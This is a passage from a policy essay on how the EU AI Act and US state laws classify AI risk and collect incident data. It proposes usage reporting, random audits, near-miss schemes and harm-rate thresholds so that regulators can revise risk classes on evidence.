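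The legislators explain their reasons for these changes in the recitals, but give no rates of harm for any of them. They describe severe harm and widespread use in the case of sexual deepfakes, and argue that the old definition of safety components was unclear and could cover too many systems.

The delay will leave the next reviews short of data. Providers' duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The yearly reviews due in 2026 and 2027 will therefore have to rely largely on news reports again. The report on the eight areas is due in August 2028. By then, the duties will have applied to listed uses for only eight months, and they will start to apply to regulated products on the day the report is due.

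Even then, many systems will be missing from the data. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### Whether the lists should be fixed

The main argument for fixed lists is legal certainty. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, some companies' wish for certainty was one reason the Commission turned to binding rules. A company can check whether the Act lists its product's purpose before it spends money on development, which it could not do if the product's risk class depended on next year's incident figures.

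Classes that closely followed recorded harm would also change by chance. Suppose a system does harm once in 10,000 uses and people use it 20,000 times a year. It would cause an average of two harms a year, but none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. A regulator that reclassified the system every year could move it to a higher or lower class even though the system had not changed.

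Fixed lists may also limit lobbying. If a single Commission decision could remove an industry's duties, companies would have reason to press for one at every review, and they hold most of the data on their own products. People whom software has wrongly rejected are much harder to organise, as the five responses from consumer organisations suggest. But companies can still lobby legislators, who can rewrite the classes and postpone the duties in the same law.

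The case against fixed lists is that new uses appear faster than legislators can write headings for them. The Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Delegated acts should be a faster way to respond to new evidence, because they can take effect about three months after the Commission adopts them, but the Commission has yet to adopt one that changes the list. The Omnibus, by contrast, took only about eight months because a deadline was approaching, and there is no such deadline for companion chatbots.

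Companies keep much of their certainty when the Commission adds uses by delegated act, because they can still read the list and get warning of a change. The restriction to eight areas is harder to justify on the evidence, because it protects companies outside those areas from an unexpected Commission decision even when the evidence of harm is strong.

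## What a law needs in order to revise its risk classes on evidence

Even a regulator that could move any use of AI into any risk class would need to know how much harm each use does and how common it is. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents. The EU rows below follow the amended AI Act as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

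| Law | Who must act | What counts | Deadline | Publication | Figure for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (incident reports) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not required | Draft form asks only how many users were affected |
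| EU, Article 72 (post-market monitoring) | Providers of high-risk systems | Data on performance over the system's lifetime | None; providers keep the data | Not required | Not specified |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Not required | None apparent |

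The New York deadline and revenue threshold come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

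The two EU articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they will produce little data until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

The European Commission has also interpreted "serious incident" narrowly. Under its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. A hiring tool that rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity could break the law without anyone having to report it. The Commission argues that a broader duty could flood authorities with reports that need no action. The final guidance had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the Omnibus.

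### Harm that nobody has to report

Reporting duties that cover only high-risk systems can't show how much harm low-risk systems do. Suppose low-risk systems cause 400 serious injuries a year, high-risk systems cause 100, and providers of high-risk systems report half of those 100. The regulator would receive 50 reports, all about high-risk systems, although low-risk systems had caused 80% of the injuries. The reports would seem to confirm the classification whether or not it was right.

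The state laws don't fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues say the California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events at a handful of developers. The California State Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot would therefore probably fall outside all of these duties. If the chatbot runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, the model's provider may have to report the death to the EU's AI Office under a separate article. The companion app's developer would have no such duty unless the app was classed as high-risk.

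Outsiders will also learn little from the reports that companies do file. Reports filed in California are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the yearly summary will not identify the models involved. A researcher who finds an incident in the news won't be able to tell whether the state has already counted it, so outsiders can't use capture-recapture, which depends on matching entries between lists. The state could do the matching itself, because it will accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

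### How medical devices change class

US medical device law has let regulators move products between risk classes for decades. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need to be reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls like good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, which include most AI devices, also need special controls such as specific performance tests. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need individual approval backed by clinical data.

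The FDA can reclassify a type of device on its own initiative or in response to a petition. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and often consults an expert panel. It must base its decision on "valid scientific evidence", which can include controlled trials, well-documented case histories and substantial experience with a device on the market, but not isolated case reports.

In January 2020, the FDA moved software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay on medical images from class III to class II. It had concluded that special controls were enough, including tests of whether the software improves the accuracy of the people reading the images. The change took about 19 months from proposal to final order.

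No AI device seems to have moved to a higher risk class, so the best example of such a move is surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. The FDA received about 1,500 reports of complications from such repairs between 2008 and 2010. Those reports prompted a review but couldn't show how often complications occurred. In the studies the FDA reviewed, the mesh had eroded through tissue in about 10% of women within a year. The FDA moved the mesh from class II to class III in January 2016, more than seven years after its first public warning.

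The middle risk class makes it easier to move a device down. The image software still misses some cancers, but its makers still have to test it. But when the EU removes a use from the high-risk list, nearly all the safety duties disappear, which makes removal harder to justify.

Device law also puts a new type of device in class III unless the FDA places it lower, whereas a new use of AI starts outside the EU's high-risk list. Device makers therefore have a reason to produce evidence of safety, while providers of unlisted AI systems have a reason not to look for harm. A law could require evidence once an unlisted use reaches, say, a million people, without regulating every new spam filter as strictly as a pacemaker.

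### Reporting how much people use a system

A regulator can't calculate the base rate of harm without data on how much AI is used, and existing reporting schemes don't collect that data. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident, and the European Commission wants its own rules to align with it. Santoro notes that neither the EU's incident reporting nor the OECD's work has solved this denominator problem.

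The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) already has fields for the system's number in the EU database and the estimated number of users affected. Adding a question about total use would be the simplest fix, but the calculated incident rate would be too high because only providers with an incident fill in the form. Suppose 100 hiring tools each screen a million applications a year, and ten of the tools have one serious incident each. Dividing the ten incidents by the use reported on the forms gives one incident per million applications, while the true rate is one per 10 million.

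Every provider in a category would therefore have to report its usage, whether or not anything went wrong. The EU database would be a natural place to record a yearly figure. Robotaxi companies in California already report their miles to the state under a similar rule.

Counting uses should take little extra work for an online service that bills by use, because the company already counts them. It would take more work for software that customers run on their own servers, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may have no way to do it. Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automated data collection, which could reduce the work but would need access to more of a company's systems.

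A yearly total reveals little about individuals, although a figure for a tool with a single customer, such as one police force, could be sensitive. Companies may also object that usage is a trade secret, an argument CalMatters reports they commonly use to avoid sharing information about their models. Publishing ranges, such as 1 million to 10 million decisions, would address much of this objection and still give researchers the order of magnitude.

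A more serious problem is that companies could choose whichever unit makes their rate of harm look lowest. The regulator would have to set each category's unit, such as applications screened or consultations assisted.

EU lawmakers have recently moved away from such standard requirements. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council removed that provision in the Omnibus to reduce burdens and let providers tailor their monitoring. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The template could include usage figures, but providers could leave them out.

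### Auditing systems declared low-risk

The EU database will list systems whose providers claim the exemption from the high-risk class, so an authority could also audit a random sample of them. If experts reviewed 300 and found none misclassified, the authority could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the systems listed under the exemption are misclassified.

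If the experts instead found six errors, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. That would be precise enough to show whether misclassification was marginal or common.

Even an audit that found no problems would provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. If 1 in 1,000 exempted systems could cause a disaster, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 74% of the time, and if the rate was 1 in 10,000, about 97% of the time. An auditor who examines a dangerous system may also find that it is classified correctly under the law, because the exemption depends on the kind of task the system performs and not on its record.

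The 1% limit holds only if the auditors catch every error. If they miss a quarter of misclassified systems, the limit rises to about 1.3%. False alarms could distort the result more, because auditors who wrongly reject 5% of valid exemptions will flag about 15 of the 300 even if every provider was right. Since people often disagree about the Act's classes, two auditors should assess each system independently before comparing answers.

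A simple random sample also gives an app with 50 users the same weight as one with 50 million. If providers reported usage, the authority could make each system's chance of selection proportional to its use. If the sample then contained no misclassified systems, such systems would probably account for less than about 1% of use, which comes closer to measuring how much AI use is low-risk.

At an assumed €20,000 per system, 300 audits would cost €6 million, while the Commission once estimated the total cost of complying with the high-risk rules at €100 million to €500 million. Auditors would need confidential access to designs and perhaps to personal data, but the public would need only the totals. Companies couldn't easily prepare for a random audit, but they could avoid the sample by claiming that their system has no listed purpose, since such systems don't have to be in the database. To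 sample those systems, an authority would need another list, such as apps in an app store or software that public bodies have bought.

The Act only partly allows such an audit. Authorities can ask for a provider's written reasons, but they can fully evaluate a system only if they have sufficient reason to suspect that it is high-risk, and random selection doesn't meet that test. Illinois's audits won't make up for this, because they cover a few large developers rather than a sample of everyday uses.

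### Near misses and reports from the public

Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system for reporting incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations could voluntarily report others, and members of the public could submit their own. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. Dixon and Frase based the proposal on other industries. In health care, they found that voluntary reporting had left out incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. In transport, they found that investigation boards had identified root causes, which led to better safety rules.

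Near misses are especially suited to voluntary reporting. If a doctor corrects a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note, nobody is hurt and nobody has a legal duty to report it, but the same error could injure the next patient. American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting such events since 1976. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

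A similar system for AI would cost little compared with audits, but it would need strong privacy rules, because a description of a failed medical consultation could identify the patient. It might also encourage companies to admit failures they now hide for fear of lawsuits. The protection would have to exclude actual injuries and deliberate violations, so that a company couldn't use a confidential report to hide a harm from its victims.

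A regulator can't calculate a rate from near-miss reports, because a company that files many may just be more honest than its competitors. The regulator should use the reports to find dangers worth measuring. If it used them to decide a system's risk class, companies would soon stop filing them.

### Thresholds and expiry dates

A law could also state in advance what evidence triggers a review. Mengesha and colleagues offer one possible basis. They classify a type of harm by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling:

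- **Escalating:** both are rising, which calls for urgent investigation and possibly new rules.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, so regulators should keep monitoring.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, so the remaining users may need targeted protection.
- **Receding:** both are falling, and existing measures may be enough.

Underreporting distorts trends less than absolute rates, as long as the share of harms reported stays constant. But a trend doesn't show whether the level of harm is acceptable. In Mengesha and colleagues' own case, chatbots' answers to suicidal users most likely fell into the mitigating group, even though by their estimate about a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 still received a bad answer. Under a trigger based only on trends, this would have counted as a success.

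A law could also set thresholds for the harm rate itself. It might start a review of a low-risk use when the rate is clearly above 1 in 10,000 uses, and consider relaxing the duties on a high-risk use when the rate is clearly below 1 in 100,000. In a sample of 100,000 uses, it would take at least 16 harms to show that the rate is above the upper threshold, because a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce ten on average and could easily produce 15 by chance. Showing that the rate is below the lower threshold would take about 300,000 uses without any harm. The tenfold gap between the thresholds would keep a few chance events from moving a use back and forth between risk classes.

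Both thresholds would need adjusting for severity, since a rate that is tolerable for lost emails is not tolerable for deaths. A single death might justify an investigation even if it didn't justify a change of class.

Thresholds also give companies a reason not to look for harm. A provider that never checks whether applicants were wrongly rejected will record no wrongful rejections, and could appear to qualify for lighter duties. A law could prevent this by requiring an independent check of how well the provider detects harm, and by not counting missing data as evidence of safety. These checks would add to the cost, so they make the most sense for systems that are widely used or could cause severe harm.

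An expiry date on a risk class would force a decision when no threshold is reached. If high-risk duties expired automatically, companies would gain from delaying the review. If low-risk status expired, regulators could face thousands of renewals at once, and small companies might lose their status because they couldn't afford a study. As a compromise, low-risk status could expire only for widely used categories, such as companion chatbots, and regulators could review the whole category instead of each product.

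The Act currently exempts older high-risk systems from the duties indefinitely when the customers are private. A five-year limit would also have given providers enough time to comply, which was the legislators' aim.

### The power to act on a review

Data and triggers matter only if someone can act on them. California requires its Department of Technology to review new evidence every year. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the review includes the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review also concerns which developers the law covers, and would not create a duty for a hiring tool or a companion app.

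LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the consequences of incident reports in California are unclear. A law could answer that objection by requiring the regulator to publish a decision, with reasons, within a set time after a threshold is reached, even if it decides to change nothing.

The FDA can move a device up or down by the same procedure. The European Commission can reclassify AI uses only within the areas that the AI Act already lists. A law could extend this power to every area, but any classification outside those areas would lapse after perhaps two years unless Parliament and the Council confirmed it. The Commission could use that time to collect usage figures and count harms, so legislators would have a measured rate of harm when they voted.

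The AI Office could set out such a procedure in the "objective and participative methodology" that Article 112(11) of the Act requires it to develop for evaluating risk levels and adding systems to the Act's lists. The article sets no deadline and doesn't mention rates of harm, but nothing in it prevents the Office from asking for the counts of harms and uses needed to calculate them.
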